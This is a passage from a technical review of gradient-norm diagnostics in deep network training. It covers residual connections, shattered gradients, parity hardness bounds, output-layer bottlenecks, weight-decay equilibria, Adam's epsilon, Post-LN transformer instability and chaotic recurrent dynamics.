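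A low cosine is only weak evidence of a problem, because reordering the hidden units gives many other sets of weights that compute the same function, and training may be moving towards one of those. We also rarely know good weights in advance. Other useful statistics include how well the gradients from different examples agree and how much the gradient would change if the labels were different.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

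He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained convolutional networks without residual connections on CIFAR-10, with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. The deeper networks had higher training error, which overfitting can't explain, and at 110 layers the error was above 60%.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, where a plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Adding residual connections reversed the ordering. The validation errors were:

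| Depth | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network could have done at least as well as the 18-layer one, because it could contain a copy of the trained 18-layer network, with each additional layer passing its input on unchanged. ReLU would leave these inputs unchanged because they are already non-negative. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over the minibatch, but the learned scale and shift can undo this rescaling. The cancellation is exact when batch normalisation uses fixed averages instead of minibatch statistics.

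Writing $E$ for the training error, the construction gives

$$E_{\text{best}}(34) \le E_{\text{reached}}(18) < E_{\text{reached}}(34).$$

The gap between the errors the two networks reached is therefore an optimisation artefact. It is only a lower bound on the deeper network's optimisation shortfall, since even better weights may exist for that network.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their deeper plain network, which had no skip connections, had higher training error than a shallower one. Batch normalisation kept the forward signals from dying out, and they checked that the back-propagated gradients had healthy norms. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

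He and colleagues' norm check is hard to interpret because they gave no figures and did not say when in training they made it. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) found in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that timing matters a great deal. In very wide, fully connected ReLU networks with batch normalisation and no residual connections, the squared gradient norm at initialisation grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer, so the norm itself would grow about 670-fold over 34 layers. But after a single training step, the gradients in their experiments had a much smaller range. The same network can therefore have exploding gradients before the first update and fairly even ones afterwards. He and colleagues' networks were convolutional, so the exact rate may not carry over.

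*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reproduced the problem in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks, but only from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for the 44-layer plain network because larger values did not work.

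Later methods trained plain networks without adding residual connections. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained 10,000-layer plain networks by choosing initial convolutions that preserve the length of every signal, rather than just the average length. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) combines careful initialisation with changes to the activation functions that don't alter which functions the network can represent. With K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, this method trained plain networks about as fast as standard residual networks.

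The copied network also provides the known weights $w^*$ needed to measure $\cos\theta$. A simpler test is to start training the deep network from these weights. If it keeps the lower training error, the difficulty is in getting from the random initial weights to the good ones.

### Gradients that stop agreeing between examples

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that deep plain networks are hard to train because gradients for similar inputs become unrelated. They demonstrated this on a small network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. At initialisation, they computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced points. Neighbouring points had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, like successive positions in a random walk, but with 24 layers the derivatives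 looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

The decay rate follows from counting paths. Take a unit separated from the output by $L$ layers of $N$ ReLU units. The derivative of the output with respect to this unit is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. When the weights are independent with mean zero and variance $2/N$, different paths are uncorrelated. The variance of the derivative then depends on how many paths are active for one input, and the covariance between two inputs depends on how many are active for both. If half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, then

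$$\text{variance} = \left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^L\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

The gradient for a single input keeps the same typical size at every depth, so its norm looks healthy. But after 24 layers, the correlation between the gradients for two inputs is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

A residual connection adds a path that stays open for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation falls as (3/4)^L. Batch normalisation slows the decay much further, especially if a small factor $\beta$ scales down each layer's contribution to the residual route:

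| Network | Variance | Correlation for large $L$ | Correlation at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1$ | $1/2^L$ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $2^L$ | $(3/4)^L$ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | $L$ | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 0.1$ | $0.01(L-1)+1$ | about $10/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.7 |

Low correlation matters because training averages gradients over a minibatch. If $B$ gradients have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$. With 256 examples and a correlation of 0.7, the average keeps about 84% of the typical length of a single gradient. With a correlation near zero, it keeps only a sixteenth, and nearly all of that is noise that changes from one minibatch to the next. Once the correlation is negligible, the length of the average depends on the batch size and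 no longer on depth, so a plot of norm against depth can still look flat.

The most direct measurement is the correlation between gradients from different examples. Balduzzi and colleagues also used effective rank, which is calculated from a matrix with one example's gradient in each column. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The result is 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction, and equals the number of examples if the gradients have equal lengths and are all perpendicular. Dividing it by the value for a random matrix of the same shape shows how close the gradients are to white noise. In convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones. The average gradient also shrank faster in the plain networks, relative to the variation between examples.

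These statistics need a baseline, such as a shallower network on the same data, because gradients can also disagree when the examples require different changes. The formula for plain networks is also idealised. Balduzzi and colleagues found that its assumption about active units holds on average with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth. But Yang and colleagues calculate that, with batch normalisation, the variance grows instead of staying at 1. They do find a similar loss of agreement, with the covariance between the gradients of two minibatches decaying exponentially as the gradients pass back through the layers.

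To test whether shattering causes the training difficulty, Balduzzi and colleagues designed initial weights that prevent it. Each unit outputs both $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer starts with weights $W$ for the first and $-W$ for the second. Since

$$W\,\text{ReLU}(x) - W\,\text{ReLU}(-x) = Wx,$$

the whole network starts out linear, and the derivative of its output is the same for every input. It can become nonlinear as soon as training changes the two sets of weights differently.

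On CIFAR-10, this network performed about as well as a residual network at depths of up to 198 layers, while the same architecture with ordinary initial weights got steadily worse with depth. This is strong evidence of an optimisation artefact, because only the initial weights differed. It is weaker evidence that shattering was the cause, because the new weights were also orthogonal, so they preserved the lengths of signals. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that orthogonal weights alone can make very deep plain networks trainable. Comparing orthogonal weights with and without the mirrored signs would separate the two effects.

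The theory covers only networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, and they leave open how it affects the rest of the run.

### Gradients that barely depend on the task

A gradient can also have a healthy norm while being almost the same for every possible target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this for parities of random subsets of the input bits. For $d$ input bits there are $2^d$ subsets, each with its own parity function. Their network did no better than guessing on this task at about 30 bits, even though it had $10d$ hidden ReLU units and $3d/2$ are enough to represent any of these functions.

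Write $p(x)$ for the network's prediction, $h(x)$ for the correct answer of 1 or −1, and $u(x)$ for the vector of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the full gradient is

$$\nabla F_h = \mathbb{E}[p(x)\,u(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,u(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. Each of its entries measures how strongly the parity correlates with one function $u_j$, the derivative for a single weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once: by Bessel's inequality, its squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most $\mathbb{E}[u_j^2]$. The average over parities is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[u_j^2]/2^d$. Adding up all the weights gives the bound

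$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\big\|\nabla F_h - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}\big\|^2 \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}, \qquad G^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|u(x)\|^2.$$

The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every differentiable architecture. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has length at most $G/32{,}768$.

The first term can be much larger. It is the gradient of half the mean squared prediction, so following it pushes all the predictions towards zero, whatever the target. A run can therefore have an ordinary gradient norm while the network learns only to shrink its predictions.

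Once the predictions are near zero, the full gradient is tiny, but minibatch noise keeps the logged norm much larger. With 100 examples per batch, the logged norm would be about $G/10$, more than 3,000 times the norm of the part of the gradient that depends on the target. Averaging the noise down to that level would take about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs.

The bound is an average over parities, so it doesn't show that any particular one is hard to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits. The bound also doesn't prove that SGD cannot learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn them in polynomial time, given small enough batches and specially constructed initial weights that do not depend on the chosen parity.

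Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a fixed parity can be hard too. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent with added noise. Such a network can represent the parity of $k$ bits with $k+1$ hidden units, but training needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to make real progress. For ordinary settings, the constants in the theorem require hundreds of bits or more, so it does not directly explain failures at 30 bits. Their loss, the negative product of the prediction and the correct answer, has no term that is the same for every target. The full gradient is therefore exponentially small, which would be visible in its norm if minibatch noise did not mask it.

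For other losses, a better measurement compares the gradient for the real labels with the gradient for random ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, define the gradient alignment as

$$\text{GAL}_f = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\big\|\Gamma_f(\theta) - \Gamma_r(\theta)\big\|^2,$$

where $\Gamma_f$ is the full gradient for the real target, $\Gamma_r$ is the full gradient for coin-flip labels, and the average is over random initial weights. Despite its name, this is a squared distance, so a value near zero means that the real labels have almost no effect on the gradient. On a finite sample, two sets of random labels also give different gradients. The real labels carry a detectable signal only if their difference from random labels is larger than that.

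Abbe and colleagues show that whether a network learns the parity of all the bits can depend on its initial weights. With Gaussian initial weights, the gradient alignment is exponentially small, and a two-layer ReLU network stays at chance for any polynomial number of steps. With initial weights of 1 and −1 in the hidden layer, a large enough network of the same kind learns the task. If the inputs are also 1 and −1, the input to each hidden unit determines how many of them differ in sign from their weights, and whether that number is odd or even gives the parity, up to a fixed sign for each unit. Since the same architecture can learn the task, the failure with Gaussian weights is an optimisation artefact.

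A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows a similar failure on a much smaller parity. Each example contained $k$ images of a line sloping up or down, and the network had to report the parity of the slopes. One part of the network gave each image a score, and another part combined the scores. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained the first part on the slope of each image, it succeeded within 2,500 steps. The extra labels did not change the architecture, so weights that solve the task existed in both cases.

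They then measured a signal-to-noise ratio at initialisation:

$$\frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,u(x)]\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x)\,u(x) - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,u(x)]\big\|^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the parity of the slopes, and $u$ contains the derivatives for the last layer of the part that scores the images. The ratio became extremely small at three images, where training began to fail. The ratio includes only the part of the gradient that depends on the target, whereas McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale would include a shared push towards zero in the signal. A weak signal explains why training made no progress even before it could have reached a local minimum, which an earlier study had blamed for a similar failure.

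### The output layer as a gradient bottleneck

In Godey and Artzi's toy language, SpamLang, every sequence repeats a single symbol, yet their transformer could not learn it with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols. They prove that suitable weights exist, using only two features. Each symbol gets its own point on a circle, and the last hidden layer outputs a long vector pointing at the current symbol. The correct symbol then gets the highest score, and lengthening the vector brings its probability as close to 1 as desired.

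This construction is impractical for a large vocabulary. With 131,072 evenly spaced points, neighbouring symbols are so close together that the vector would need a length of nearly a billion to make their scores differ by 1. But the transformer had 576 features, so good weights exist without enormous numbers. If each symbol gets a random vector of length 1 in 576 dimensions, the cosine between any two is almost certainly below 0.3. A hidden vector of length 30 in the correct symbol's direction would then give the wrong symbols a combined probability of about 0.01% at most.

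Godey and Artzi tried several learning rates at each vocabulary size, starting from 1,024 symbols. Most rates worked with small vocabularies, but training became more sensitive to high rates as the vocabulary grew, until no rate worked. The models with the largest vocabularies had learned the rule only partly, since the text they generated sometimes repeated a symbol for a few steps before changing to another.

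Godey and Artzi attribute this kind of failure to the output layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the symbols' scores has $V$ entries, one for each symbol. Backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the output weights, which leaves only $D$ entries, one for each feature. The multiplication removes any part of the score gradient that is perpendicular to all $D$ columns of the output matrix. In five families of pretrained language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, it removed 95–99% of the gradient's norm.

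Per-layer gradient norms cannot reveal this loss, because it happens before the gradient reaches the last hidden layer. The output weights also rescale the part that survives, so the norms in earlier layers can be any size. The cosine between the full score gradient and the surviving part does reveal the loss, and was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. However, this cosine is not independent evidence of the loss, because a projection that removes a fraction $f$ of a vector's norm always gives a cosine of $\sqrt{1-f^2}$. That is 0.31 for a loss of 95% and 0.14 for 99%.

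A random output layer would also lose about this much of the gradient norm. A random $D$-dimensional subspace keeps about $\sqrt{D/V}$ of the norm, or 0.1 to 0.3 when $D$ is between 1% and 10% of $V$. Godey and Artzi found that a well-chosen subspace could keep much more, because a fairly small number of directions contain 50–70% of the signal.

It is less clear how much the missing part of the gradient harms training. The hidden layers still receive the exact gradient of the loss with respect to their own weights. The missing part describes changes to the scores that no change in the hidden features could produce while the output weights stay fixed. The 95–99% figure therefore compares the network with a hypothetical one that could adjust every score separately. Godey and Artzi made this comparison directly by moving the scores the same distance along the full and compressed gradients, and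 found that the compressed direction lowered the loss far less.

They also trained eight language models with about 2 billion weights on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer, but their output layers passed through a narrower step whose width ranged from 32 to 4,096. The model with the widest step reached the narrowest model's final loss within 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. But narrowing the output layer also reduces the range of probability distributions the model can express, so this experiment mixes an optimisation artefact with a possible representational limit.

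SpamLang avoids that problem, but its larger vocabularies also gave the model far fewer chances to learn about each symbol. Every sequence contains 64 copies of one symbol, so the roughly 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary came from only about five of the 640,000 training sequences, compared with 625 at the smallest. Using the same vectors to read symbols and to score them could in principle have let the model copy any symbol without learning about each one separately. This made little difference, which counts against the explanation that the model had too few chances to learn.

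Attempted repairs did not confirm the mechanism either. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the output weights towards orthogonality, penalising misalignment between the score gradient and the actual change in the scores, and sending the gradient back through different weights. All three slowed training. They conclude that the bottleneck needs a new output design, but the same results would be expected if the compression were not the main obstacle. Testing the narrower output layers from their language-model experiment on SpamLang could help to settle this, because reducing the width with the vocabulary and data held fixed would increase the compression while leaving the task representable.

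## When is an alarming gradient norm harmless?

Training can be going well even when one layer's gradient is a hundred times larger than another's, or when the global norm doubles late in a run. Some of these patterns depend only on how the weights represent a function, and others disappear when the optimiser turns the gradient into a step.

### One function, many gradient norms

Take a network with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give $f(x) = x$. At an input of 1 and an error of 1, the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ has these gradients:

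| $(w_1, w_2)$ | Gradient for $w_1$ | Gradient for $w_2$ | Total norm | Gradient × weight, in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 and 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 and 1 |

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. If one layer is enlarged and the other is shrunk to keep every prediction the same, the enlarged layer's gradient shrinks and the other's grows. Here, the two gradients start equal and end up differing by a factor of 100.

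The same applies to ReLU networks, because ReLU passes on any positive factor unchanged. In a ten-layer network without biases, suppose we multiply the weights of layer $i$ by $2^{i-5.5}$. The factors multiply to 1, so the function does not change, but each layer's gradient is divided by that layer's factor. If the gradient norms were equal before, each is now twice that of the next layer, and the first layer's is 512 times the last layer's. On a logarithmic plot, this looks like a gradient exploding towards the input.

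Multiplying each layer's gradient norm by its weight norm removes the effect, as the last column of the table shows. The product measures how strongly the loss responds to a given percentage change in the layer's weights.

The imbalance can still affect training. At a minimum of the two-weight loss, the sharpness is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second. The largest stable learning rate for gradient descent therefore falls from 1 to 0.02. Multiplying the learning rate for $w_1$ by 100 and dividing the one for $w_2$ by 100 would restore the original training run exactly.

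Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, use this kind of correction to prove that exponentially growing Jacobians do not by themselves make a network hard to train. From any trainable network, they can construct another that has such Jacobians and reaches the same error in the same number of steps. They therefore propose a measure that ignores rescaling, the gradient scale coefficient. For the loss $C$ and a layer with $n_i$ units and activations $h_i$, it is

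$$\text{GSC}_i = \frac{\|\partial C/\partial h_i\|\,\|h_i\|}{\sqrt{n_i}\;C}.$$

If rescaling makes the activations ten times larger, it makes the derivatives ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. A coefficient of 5 means that a random 1% change in the layer's activations typically changes the loss by about 5%.

This measure removes some alarms but raises others. Philipp and colleagues computed it for seven fully connected 50-layer designs with random initial weights. It grew almost exponentially towards the input in four of them, three of which used normalisation layers. In ReLU networks, the measure exploded with batch normalisation but not without normalisation. Keeping the activations at a steady size is therefore not enough to prevent exploding gradients.

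They then trained the four exploding designs on CIFAR-10 and tuned a separate learning rate for every layer, so a difference in gradient scale alone should have done little harm. The designs with larger coefficients still ended with higher training error. Four designs are too few to establish a general law, especially as they also differed in activation function and normalisation. A plausible explanation is that when the loss is very sensitive to a layer, only small relative changes to its weights are useful, so learning takes many more steps.

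Batch normalisation added a second problem. With 1,000 examples per minibatch, its estimates of the mean and spread have a relative error of about 3%. Once the coefficient exceeds about 32, this noise can change the loss by as much as the loss itself. Training error for the ReLU network with batch normalisation stayed above 89%, compared with 90% for guessing, until Philipp and colleagues switched to full-batch training. A large coefficient that remains after correcting for scale is therefore worth taking seriously.

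### Shrinking weights in normalised layers

If a normalisation layer directly follows a set of weights $w$, multiplying them by any positive $c$ leaves the loss unchanged: $L(cw) = L(w)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g\| = \frac{G}{\|w\|},$$

where $G$ is the gradient norm the layer would have if its weights pointed in the same direction but had length 1.

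Combining this with the balance that Defazio uses to explain late rises, $\|g\|/\|w\| \approx \sqrt{2\lambda/\alpha}$, shows how far the norm can drift. Solving for both lengths gives

$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{G}\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\lambda}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \|g\| \approx \sqrt{G}\left(\frac{2\lambda}{\alpha}\right)^{1/4}.$$

If $G$ stays constant and the learning rate falls a hundredfold, the weight norm eventually shrinks by a factor of 3.2 and the gradient norm grows by the same factor. In practice the weights lag behind the learning rate, so the gradient norm rises less. If the product of the two norms stays flat, shrinking weights can explain the whole rise.

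The balance also gives the gradient-to-weight ratio to expect in a particular run. Defazio trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. The formula predicts a ratio of 0.045 for these settings, and the normalised layers soon settled near it despite starting at different ratios. A ratio of 0.045 is therefore normal for that recipe, but the normal value changes with the learning rate and weight decay.

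Even in a healthy run, a late rise in the gradient norm can do harm. At the balance point, each SGD step turns the weights by an angle of about $\alpha\|g\|/\|w\| = \sqrt{2\lambda\alpha}$. A hundredfold cut in the learning rate then reduces the turning only tenfold, so training settles less than the schedule is meant to make it. This may be why Defazio's corrected weight decay also lowered the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) raises a similar concern about training without a falling schedule, where a rising gradient norm indicates a growing effective learning rate. In one of its comparisons, the norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

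Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, accepts the correction but disputes the geometric argument for it. Most layers in Defazio's language model are not directly followed by normalisation, so their gradients need not be perpendicular to their weights. Chou also trained a vision transformer while cancelling the weight-norm growth caused by the perpendicular part of each update. The weight and gradient norms hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary training. Chou instead derives the correction by assuming that updates eventually become independent of the weights.

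This experiment may not separate the two explanations, though. Momentum makes successive updates point in similar directions, so each update partly repeats earlier ones already in the weights and directly increases the weights' length. With the usual momentum of 0.9, Chou's formula implies that the perpendicular part of the updates supplies only about 5% of the growth in length, so removing it should make little difference under either explanation.

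The weights also shrink with optimisers very different from SGD and Adam. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports runs with Muon, which fixes the size of each update regardless of the gradient's size. With constant weight decay, the weight norm fell by about 60% from its peak. In a scale-invariant layer, that drop alone would make the gradient about 2.5 times as large. Scaling the weight decay with the learning rate kept the weight norm almost constant.

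Shrinking weights do not explain every drift in the gradient norm. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the training of a 70-billion-parameter language model over 1.25 million steps. The weight norm peaked near step 200,000 and then declined. The gradient norm rose until about halfway through training and then fell, though it stayed above its initial level. Both norms therefore fell in the second half, whereas shrinking weights alone would have raised the gradient norm and kept the product of the two constant. The developers call the late fall non-standard and do not explain it. The finished model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, an open model of similar size, so the odd trajectory was not a sign of failure.

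### What Adam cancels

Averaging a loss over 1,000 tokens instead of adding it up divides every gradient by 1,000. Under SGD, learning becomes 1,000 times slower unless the learning rate changes too. Under Adam it makes almost no difference, because the step for each weight is

$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

and dividing all the gradients by 1,000 divides both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 1,000. The constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. A sudden change of scale still affects the steps until the running means catch up.

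Adam cancels the scale of the gradient but not the scale of the weights. In the two-weight network, a consistent gradient moves both weights by about $\alpha$ per step, which changes the output by about $2\alpha$ at the weights (1, 1) and $10.1\alpha$ at (10, 0.1). The rescaled network is therefore five times as sensitive to a step under Adam, compared with fifty times under SGD. The same pair of gradient norms is less worrying with Adam, but the difference between them still matters.

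The cancellation also fails when the gradients are close to $\epsilon$. For a weight with a constant gradient of size $a$, the step is $\alpha a/(a+\epsilon)$. That is 99% of the normal step when $a$ is 100 times $\epsilon$, half when they are equal and only 1% when $a$ is a hundredth of $\epsilon$. In a layer with $n$ weights, the typical gradient equals $\epsilon$ when the layer's gradient norm is

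$$\|g_i\| = \epsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the typical step halves when the gradient norm falls to 0.000001 in a layer of 10,000 weights, or to 0.0001 in a layer of 100 million. A norm of 0.0001 would therefore be harmless in the smaller layer. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues found that updates shrank in their larger transformers as typical gradients approached the default $\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ restored the updates and improved the loss.

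Rounding can also erase very small weight updates. When the learning rate in the K2-V2 run fell below 1% of its peak, the weight norm almost stopped changing. The developers suspected a limit of numerical precision and kept the rate at 1% of its peak for the rest of pre-training. Detecting this kind of stall requires measuring the change in the weights directly, because the gradient norm is computed before the update is applied.

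### Unequal gradients in Post-LN transformers

Transformers provide a well-studied case in which an alarming gradient profile may not be the cause of a real failure. Each sub-layer $F$ has a residual connection and a normalisation step, LN. The original design, Post-LN, normalises after adding the two routes together, while most recent language models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the input to $F$:

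$$\text{Post-LN: } \text{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x + F(\text{LN}(x)).$$

Deep Post-LN models are much harder to train. Their gradients can vanish towards the input because they have to pass through every normalisation step, so vanishing gradients seemed the obvious cause of the difficulty.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, tested this on translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. At initialisation, the gradient vanished in Post-LN decoders but not in Post-LN encoders. They could therefore remove the vanishing gradient by combining a Post-LN encoder with a Pre-LN decoder. They also built Admin, a Post-LN model with different initial scales, which still had vanishing gradients. With 18 layers in each half, the results were:

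| Encoder | Decoder | Vanishing gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Post-LN | yes | diverged |
| Post-LN | Pre-LN | no | diverged |
| Pre-LN | Pre-LN | no | converged |
| Admin | Admin | yes | converged |

Training failed without a vanishing gradient and succeeded with one, so the vanishing gradient was neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. Despite its vanishing gradient, Admin scored 29.03 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 28.38 for Pre-LN. Liu and colleagues also found that adaptive optimisers made updates of similar size even where the gradients in attention layers were very unequal.

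They blame the instability on amplified output changes. Let $\beta_i^2$ be the share of sub-layer $i$'s output variance that comes from $F$ instead of the residual route. A small random change to all the weights changes the network's output by an amount proportional to $\sum_i \beta_i^2$. In Pre-LN, the residual route accumulates more variance with depth, so the share falls as $1/i$ and the sum grows with the logarithm of depth. In Post-LN, repeated normalisation keeps the share constant, so the sum grows in proportion to depth. For an 18-layer encoder, which has 36 sub-layers, the sum is about 4.2 in Pre-LN but 18 in Post-LN if the share is one half.

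Measurements with random weight changes fitted these growth rates closely. Actual Adam updates fitted less well, but they still changed the output of Post-LN models far more than that of Pre-LN models. Admin multiplies the residual route by a learnable scale, chosen so that the output change initially grows as slowly as in Pre-LN. Its success supports the explanation that amplification causes the failure, but changing the initial scales may also affect training in other ways. The evidence for amplification is therefore weaker than the evidence against vanishing gradients.

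Admin also shows that the failure was an optimisation artefact. After training, the normalisation layers and neighbouring weights can absorb the extra scales, which leaves an ordinary Post-LN network that computes the same function. Good weights therefore existed for the 18-layer Post-LN model that diverged.

The cause of the failure is still in dispute. In *B2T Connection*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) again attributed the instability to vanishing gradients, after finding that gradient norms dropped sharply across the normalisation steps. They added a connection that bypasses all but the last normalisation in each layer, and their 18-layer model trained. But the connection also gives the residual route a larger share of the output, which should reduce amplification. Admin trained in their comparison too, which is hard to explain if vanishing gradients are the main obstacle.

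Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, revived the same diagnosis for language models. They calculate that each normalisation step multiplies the gradient on the residual route by about $1/\sqrt{2}$, which would leave about 0.0004% of it after 36 sub-layers. But this leaves out the gradient that passes through $F$. Liu and colleagues include that gradient and show that, under their assumptions, it makes up for the loss in encoders.

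Chen and Wei multiply the residual route by the number of sub-layers $N$ and add another normalisation step before $F$, which lets them train models with more than 1,000 sub-layers. This brings the gradient factor close to 1, but also reduces $F$'s share to roughly $1/N^2$. The repair removes both suspected causes, so we cannot tell from its success which one mattered.

The latest experiments suggest that vanishing gradients may have a different role. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, trained a 48-layer Post-LN language model that was stable for 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed at 0.0008. In the second run, around step 2,644, the internal vectors for different tokens suddenly became nearly identical, and the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within a few steps. In runs that collapsed at still higher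 learning rates, the loss stayed near that of a model that always predicts the overall token frequencies.

Wang and colleagues argue that the vanishing gradient keeps the model from recovering, but they do not know what triggers the collapse. The small norms alone don't show that the early layers stopped learning, because AdamW would enlarge their steps again within tens of updates unless the gradients were near $\epsilon$ or mostly noise. Measuring the size and direction of the updates would help show whether those layers were still learning. Because the same architecture trained successfully at the lower learning rate, the collapse was an optimisation artefact, whatever triggered it.

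### Finding the right comparison

No single threshold separates healthy gradient norms from harmful ones. Judging a norm requires comparing it with the size of the weights, the steps the optimiser takes from it, and the norms in successful runs of the same design. Those runs should use the same batch size and loss averaging, and the norms should come from the same stage of training.

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) compares three matched pairs of Pre-LN and Post-LN runs. Before clipping, the largest gradient norm was 35 in the Pre-LN runs and 112 in the Post-LN runs. All three Pre-LN runs reached a loss of about 4.51, so a norm of 35 did not indicate failure there, even though it is far above the clipping threshold of 1 used in many language-model runs. One Post-LN run reached 4.98 and the other two stalled near 7.67. Emadi counted a spike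 whenever the norm exceeded twice the median of up to 50 preceding updates, which adjusts for each run's normal level. Post-LN runs averaged 35 spikes and Pre-LN runs averaged 9, mostly because Post-LN had many more in the first 150 updates.

A gradient norm that matches a healthy run of another design does not show that training is going well. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) compares Pre-LN vision transformers with a version that replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function called Derf. Even when the gradient grew by the same amount across the layers of both designs, the Derf networks tended to learn more slowly.

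## Can the task itself make gradients explode or vanish?

For some tasks, the weights that do the task can produce exploding gradients, or the gradient can be almost zero until training is already close to those weights. Most of the repairs so far address problems with the training setup instead, such as poor initial weights or an unsuitable step size.

### Chaotic targets

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially although the states stay within a bounded range. The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the average rate of this growth per step. Over a long run of $T$ steps, the product of the Jacobians for the individual steps multiplies a typical small difference by a factor of roughly

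$$e^{\lambda_{\max}T}.$$

If the exponent is positive, nearby states separate. If it is negative, they converge.

Backpropagation through a recurrent network multiplies the same Jacobians that determine whether the network is chaotic. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) used this in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* to prove that chaotic networks have exploding gradients. If a network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, its loss gradient stays bounded however long the sequence. If the network is chaotic, the derivatives of its state with respect to its weights diverge for almost every starting state, and so does the loss gradient. The proof covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and other common designs. A network must be chaotic to reproduce a chaotic system when running on its own, so switching between these architectures does not prevent exploding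 gradients.

The tent map is a simple example. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns

$$x_{t+1} = a\,\min(x_t,\,1-x_t), \qquad a = 2.$$

A recurrent network with two ReLU units can compute the tent map exactly, as $a\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2a\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ with $a = 2$, so representation is not the obstacle. The map's slope is always 2 or −2, which makes the Lyapunov exponent $\ln 2$, about 0.69. An error of one millionth in the starting value doubles at every step and is as large as the whole range after about 20 steps.

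Suppose that training has to find $a$. The derivative $D_t$ of the state with respect to $a$ follows

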